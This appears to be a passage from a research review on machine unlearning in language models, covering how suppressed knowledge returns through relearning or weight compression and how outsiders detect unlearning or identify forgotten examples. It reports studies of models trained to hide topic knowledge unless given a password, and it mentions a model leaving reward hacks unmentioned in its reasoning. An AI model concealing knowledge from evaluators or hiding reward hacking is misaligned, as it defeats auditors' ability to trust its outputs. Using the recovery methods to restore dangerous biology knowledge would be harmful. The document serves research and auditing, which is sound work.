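A model may resist relearning only because the suppression training has ruined it. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) gave a 6-billion-parameter model 100 unlearning requests in a row, covering research abstracts and code, then briefly retrained it on the forgotten data. The higher learning rate in the table is six times the lower one.

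| Method and learning rate | Forget accuracy, unlearned | Retain accuracy, unlearned | Forget accuracy, relearned | Retain accuracy, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA, lower | 9% | 6% | 80% | 65% |
| GA, higher | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| NPO, lower | 51% | 52% | 83% | 66% |
| NPO, higher | 38% | 38% | 57% | 46% |

The starting model scored 79% on the forget set and 66% on the retain set. At the lower learning rate, GA seemed to have destroyed almost everything the model knew, but retraining on the forgotten data brought all of it back. The recovery on the retain set is better evidence that the knowledge was still there than the recovery on the forget set, because the retraining did not include any retain set examples.

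At the higher rate, GA permanently damaged what the model should have kept as much as what it was meant to forget. Accuracy right after unlearning was nearly the same at both rates, but the model's internal activations had drifted much further from the starting model's at the higher rate, measuring 133 compared with 12 at the lower rate. After relearning, the drift was 105 at the higher rate and 1 at the lower. An objective that keeps pushing after the answers have disappeared can therefore still leave a model easy to restore. The restorable and permanently damaged runs differed in how much training had changed the network internally.

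Xu and colleagues came closer to lasting, targeted forgetting in one case, where they combined GA with ordinary training on the retain set and updated only the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell from 79% to 28% and rose only to 32% after retraining on unrelated data. However, retain accuracy also fell, from 66% to 51%. Retraining on unrelated data is also a weaker test than retraining on the forgotten data. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of the forget set restored performance.

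*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes the same confusion between robustness and damage in models trained to forget dangerous knowledge. The models that had changed most overall regained little from relearning because their ordinary behavior had collapsed. The model trained with RMU kept most of its ordinary behavior, and relearning raised its accuracy on the forgotten material by 27 percentage points.

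### Unrelated training and compression

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) shows that even harmless further training can bring forgotten material back, but results differ on how closely the training must relate to that material. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested methods that, like RMU, redirect a model's internal activations, and found that a few related examples fully restored the knowledge, while unrelated ones did not.

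A small project posted on an online forum found otherwise. After training on unrelated material, an RMU model scored 70% on dangerous biology questions, up from 28% and close to the original 73%, and an NPO model scored 49%, up from 27%. Both models' general knowledge scores fell slightly, so a general recovery doesn't explain these gains. A model trained with GA and a retain term also improved on the biology questions, from 26% to 54%, but its general knowledge score rose from 25% to 55%, so the later training may simply have repaired a broken model.

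Multiple-choice scores can exaggerate such recoveries. In a related test, the project's author restored scores by altering the models' activations, then read a sample of the explanations the models gave for newly correct answers. Only 40–47% of these explanations supported the chosen answer. Some NPO models wrote incoherent text regardless of the question.

Compression can undo suppression without any further training. Developers often compress a model by storing its weights at lower precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.0312 to 0.0314 and the stored values are 0.01 apart, both round to 0.03 and the change disappears. Another forum project tested this on TOFU with an 8-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers on the forget set. It was 0.99 for the starting model and 0.10 for the never-trained reference.

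| Method | Before compression | With 8-bit weights | With 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA with a retain term | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.67 |
| RMU | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| SimNPO | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

Although SimNPO's objective saturates, it survived 4-bit compression much better than GA with a retain term. SimNPO had also changed the weights about twice as much, which probably explains the difference, since rounding is less likely to erase larger changes. The write-up of this comparison gives the wrong number of authors for TOFU, so its exact figures deserve some caution. In the reported JensUn tests, neither 8-bit nor 4-bit compression restored what the model had forgotten. Because the effect of compression varies by method, a developer who compresses a model before release should repeat the forgetting tests on the compressed version.

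## Whether an outsider can detect the training

Anyone who wants to restore a suppressed behavior has to know, or guess, that the model once had it. An outsider might try to find out whether developers trained a model to suppress something, what they suppressed, or whether a particular example was in the forget set. In the Montenegro case, the outsider would learn that the model has forgotten something, that it has forgotten a novelist, or that someone trained it against the question about her genre. A test for one of these may be useless for the others.

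### Recognizing an unlearned model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals and report over 90% accuracy, even on prompts unrelated to the forgotten material. According to Paper Notes' *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, a summary of the study, they used four models of 7 to 34 billion parameters and removed the dangerous knowledge covered by the WMDP benchmark with either negative preference optimization (NPO) or RMU. Some classifiers took the models' written answers as input, and others took the activations from which a model computes its logits.

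RMU trains a model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to a fixed random vector in one of the middle layers, while a retain term keeps the activations for other text close to their original values. Dang, Pham and colleagues show in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this makes the model less confident of its next token, so its answers about the forgotten material become wrong or nonsensical.

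The 90% figure does not hold for every combination. With NPO, written answers were enough to detect the training. On Zephyr-7B, the classifier was right 99–100% of the time on every kind of prompt, compared with 50% for guessing. With RMU, the results from written answers varied widely. The table combines two Wizwand lists of the study's results, *RMU Unlearning Detection on MMLU (test)* and *Unlearning Detection on UltraChat (test)*.

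| RMU model | Academic questions (MMLU) | Chat requests (UltraChat) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 54% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77% | 65% |
| Yi-34B | 96% | 87% |

Classifiers that read activations generally exceeded 90% on the RMU models and were nearly perfect even on Zephyr-7B. So NPO could be detected from the models' text, but RMU mainly from their activations. Someone who could only chat with the RMU version of Zephyr-7B would have found almost no sign of the training in its answers to these prompts.

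Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are easier to detect, but they tested only four models, each from a different family, and Llama-3.1-8B was slightly easier to detect than the larger Qwen2.5-14B.

To locate the traces, the researchers subtracted the mean from a set of activations and found the direction along which the activations varied most. With NPO, the final-layer activations of the unlearned Yi-34B had shifted away from the original model's along this direction. With RMU, the shift appeared in layer 13 but not in the final layer. Paper Notes traces the shift in layer 13 to the parts of the network that RMU had directly changed.

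The classifiers' accuracy also depended on their training data, which was half WMDP questions and half MMLU questions. When the researchers trained a text classifier only on answers to WMDP questions, it recognized the RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B 95% of the time on such questions but only 52% of the time on MMLU. An outsider therefore also needs answers to ordinary questions, both from a model already known to be unlearned and from its original. MMLU is unrelated to the forgotten topic, but the classifiers trained on the mix had been trained on other MMLU questions. UltraChat is therefore the better test of unfamiliar prompts, and accuracy was lower there.

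It is less clear whether a classifier trained on one model works on another. Chen and colleagues' poster describes strong generalization across models, but Paper Notes reports that classifiers trained on Llama-3.1-8B transferred poorly. The task also has only two classes, original and unlearned. Any further training might leave recognizable traces, so an outsider would want to know how often the classifier flags models fine-tuned for harmless purposes as unlearned.

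### Damaged fluency and subtler traces

NPO may have been easy to detect because it had damaged the models. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes meaningless output to unlearning that is too strong, for example because it lacks a retain term or runs for too many passes. The NPO version of Zephyr-7B that Gu and colleagues tested could answer hardly any general questions, so a classifier could recognize it without relying on subtler traces of the training.

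In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) raise this objection to earlier work on detection. They made models that hid their knowledge of a topic, such as athletes or wars, unless the prompt contained a password. They trained some models to do this with gradient ascent (GA), refusal training or direct preference optimization (DPO). Others kept their original weights and were only prompted to hide the topic. They then ran a classifier on short stories unrelated to the hidden topic.

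In the more realistic test, the classifier had seen only stories from other models hiding other topics, but it still recognized the trained models more than 95% of the time. Their stories were, on average, less fluent and more repetitive than those of the prompted models, with 228 different three-word sequences compared with 314. Individual stories varied a lot, but the averages support the view that much of what the classifier detects is damage from the training.

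The prompted models stayed fluent, but the classifier could still identify some of them. Its accuracy on a single story reached at most 73% when it had been given other stories from the same model. An auditor would get a more reliable result by classifying many stories from a model and taking the majority verdict. If the errors were independent and equally common for honest and concealing models, 25 stories would give the right verdict more than 99% of the time. But in the realistic test, the classifier failed on most prompted models. On models above 70 billion parameters, it did no better than chance, even when given other stories from the same model.

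Fluency therefore can't be the only signal. But the fluent models had a prompt and no suppression training, so they don't show whether an outsider could detect the training in a model that stayed fluent. A long prompt about something harmless might also change how a model writes stories.

The RMU version of Yi-34B is better evidence on that point. When the researchers used GPT-2, an older language model, to score its answers to MMLU questions, they were about as fluent as the original model's. The text classifier still identified 96% of them correctly. Suppression training can therefore probably leave a trace in the text without obvious damage, at least in one large model.

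People detect the traces less reliably than classifiers do. Ten computer science graduate students who had seen labeled examples were right 70% of the time about a DPO-trained model and 64% of the time about a prompted one. They often disagreed about individual stories.

### Finding the forgotten examples

Knowing that a model has forgotten something is different from knowing what it has forgotten. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) recover information about forgotten prompts.

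Testing whether a particular example was in the forget set is a form of membership test. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) built 258 unlearned models to try this and identified forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy (*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*). *FUMA* (Mou, Deepak and colleagues), another version of the same paper, describes the experiments in detail. Each test model was a Llama-2-7B, and most had unlearned a single question and answer about either a TOFU author or a real public figure. The attacker received five questions and had to pick the forgotten one without knowing its answer. The table shows results for questions drawn from all topics.

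| What the attacker used | Picked the forgotten question |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 20% |
| The model's answers, read by GPT-4 | 23% |
| The model's prediction loss, over several samples | 23% |
| Size of the gradient | 41% |
| Change in loss from the original model | 49% |
| Gradient in the adapter compared with other layers | 99% |

The adapter in the last row is a set of small weight matrices added to the network, and unlearning changed only these. Training raised the loss on one answer while a retain term kept the loss on neighboring questions steady. The researchers suggest that this leaves a steep bump in the loss around the forgotten question, and therefore a large gradient. Their estimates of curvature support this explanation.

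The attack in the last row also worked with 1,000 candidates, picking the right question 98% of the time. When the attacker had only a rough idea of the topics and had to search 2,878 questions about public figures, the attack was right 90% of the time.

To get the 99% result, an attacker needs the model's weights and has to know which of them belong to the adapter. A developer could remove that distinction by merging the adapter into the network before release. Using gradients from the other layers alone, the attack picked the right question only 33% of the time. Mou and colleagues expect the attack to work on models whose weights all changed, because the size of the adapter made no difference, but they did not test any such models.

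The abstract mentions four unlearning methods: GA alone, GA with ordinary training on a retain set, GA with a KL penalty, and refusal training. The researchers compared all four but used only the second in the attack experiments. The 99% figure therefore applies to one non-saturating method and doesn't show how detectable refusal training or NPO would be.

The attack appears to detect training on an example even when the training hasn't worked. In one set of experiments, it picked out the question the model was trained to forget every time, at every duration tested from 100 passes upward. Yet models with fewer than 600 passes often still gave the old answer. One model kept saying a fictitious author was born in Brussels until it switched to Montreal after 700 passes. Longer training did strengthen the trace, increasing the forgotten question's lead over the runner-up nearly sevenfold.

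*Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) defines privacy after unlearning as an attacker's inability to tell unlearned examples from ones the model never trained on. This is a harder task than the one in Mou and colleagues' experiments, where the wrong candidates were questions that the model was still supposed to know. Including questions about authors the model had never seen would test whether a large gradient partly reflects an unfamiliar answer.

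Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) also report, in *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning*, that unlearned texts remain detectable with very high confidence. But results like these depend on the comparison texts. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that how researchers choose the examples inside and outside the training data can change how well membership tests on language models perform.

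### Access to the original model

Comparing a model with its earlier version makes detection much easier. In Mou and colleagues' tests, choosing by the loss on the question alone identified the right candidate 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while choosing by the change in loss was right 49% of the time. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that comparing the two versions revealed more about membership than testing only the original.

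Researchers disagree about whether outsiders would have access to both versions of the model. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) considers this realistic because a person who asks for a deletion can often query the model before and after to confirm it. *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* (2026) assumes outsiders would not have the original, because compliance rules typically require the developer to take it offline immediately.

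Both can be right, depending on how the developer releases the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall every copy. It can withdraw a hosted model overnight, though users may have saved some of the model's answers. The strongest attack in the table works without the original model, and the classifiers in *Seamless Deception* worked on trained models without ever having been given the originals.

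### From the loss to detectability

A non-saturating loss might leave clearer traces, because it keeps changing the model after the unwanted answer has become rare. None of the studies covered here varies saturation alone while holding the strength of suppression equal, so this remains a conjecture.

*Seamless Deception* comes closest to comparing saturating and non-saturating losses. Refusal training saturates and GA does not, yet classifiers recognized models trained either way more than 95% of the time. Differences are hard to detect when accuracy is that close to 100%, and the comparison did not control for how much each method had suppressed the topic. Chen and colleagues' comparison of NPO and RMU is even less informative about saturation, because NPO acts on the probabilities of answers and RMU acts on activations. NPO, which weakens as the answer becomes rare, was easier to spot in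 text.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) compared five unlearning methods, including GA, NPO and RMU, on three models and three topics. They measured whether a model still seemed to recognize a topic internally. For each question, they subtracted the activations for an anonymous version from those for the original, which might name Harry Potter. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the topic, and scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models tested before unlearning, the differences scattered more for TOFU's invented authors than for Harry Potter.

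Unlearned models with more scatter tended to recover less of the knowledge when the prompt contained examples (a correlation of −0.51). For other ways of recovering it, the relationship could be reversed. A run counted as verified if it cut the overlap with forgotten answers below 0.10 and kept at least 80% of the original performance on retained material. Runs that meet those thresholds can still differ greatly in strength, and the correlations used nearly all 45 unlearned models instead of a matched subset.

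In the simplest case, whether the loss saturates should make no difference if the unwanted token is suppressed equally. When training targets one token in one context, GA, NPO, unlikelihood training and CE-U differ only in step size, so with small steps of plain gradient descent and no retain term, they would pass through the same sequence of networks. If developers stopped all four runs when "historical" reached a probability of 1%, the resulting models would be the same, and no test could reveal which loss had been used.

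Real training uses many examples, a retain term and an optimizer such as AdamW, so gradient ascent (GA) and a saturating loss move the weights along different paths. A fair experiment would train the same model with each loss, stop both runs at the same probability of the forgotten answers, and check that both models kept the same general abilities. Wang, Han and colleagues' method of averaging new and old weights could help match the two models. Any remaining difference in detectability would be easier to attribute to the choice of loss.

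How much saturation matters also depends on what an outsider can see. Suppose a reference model never trained to stop the behavior would say "historical fiction" for 30% of unfamiliar novelists. If a model is asked about Montenegro 13 times and never gives that answer, an outsider can calculate that the reference would do the same less than 1% of the time. This holds whether the model's true probability of giving the answer is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Telling those two probabilities apart from text alone would take about 4,600 answers, but someone who could read log-probabilities would see the difference immediately (−6.9 compared with −20.7).

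A saturating loss can leave a less extreme probability than a non-saturating one, but the suppression can still be detected. Training with a loss anchored at the reference model's probability would be harder to detect from that probability alone, although its effects on other text might still reveal it. Extreme probabilities are also informative in membership tests, as shown by the signals that reversed after training with Yin and colleagues' hinge loss.

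### Auditors and attackers

An auditor may want to know whether a model is hiding something its developer has not disclosed. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) notes that developers keep training processes and most internal audits private, so outsiders have little information. If a model can hide dangerous knowledge during a safety evaluation, a low score may mean only that the test failed to reveal that knowledge. Ashok and colleagues therefore want auditors to have access to the weights, since classifiers that read only text failed on large prompted models.

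An auditor often needs to know what information a model leaves out, not just that it was trained to suppress something. Many commercial models have had some training to refuse dangerous requests, so Ashok and colleagues avoided dangerous topics in their experiments. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the written reasoning of the Chinese model DeepSeek with its final answers on sensitive topics, and recovered information that the answers had omitted. This method works only while the reasoning still contains that information, and training could remove it. In the run that Google analyzed in its Gemini 4 Argon report, pressure on the written reasoning increased the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned.

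Developers can also make suppression detectable on purpose. *ForgetMark* (2026) trains a model to suppress its answers to a small secret set of questions. The owner can later test whether a suspected copy also assigns low probability to the usual answers. The method chooses questions that the original model answered confidently and consistently, so an unrelated model is unlikely to show the same gaps.

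The same traces can expose information that a developer had good reason to delete. If someone has asked a company to remove a claim about a criminal conviction, an outsider who identifies the question the model was trained to forget may learn that the claim was in the training data, even if the model no longer repeats it. Deepak and colleagues warn that tests for these traces can also reveal a developer's internal policies. Chen and colleagues worry that attackers could use the traces to choose models whose unlearning they will try to reverse.

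*Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues that developers should worry less about matching a model that was never trained on the data and more about what the deployed model produces. A model never trained on the data can still infer private facts or generate harmful text. A developer could also fabricate a training record that appears to prove the data was never used, even though the resulting model is the same.

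This is persuasive for pathogen instructions, where a developer might openly announce the removal and the danger is that someone recovers the instructions. It is less persuasive for a private person's deletion request, because evidence of the deletion can reveal something about the person even when the output is harmless.
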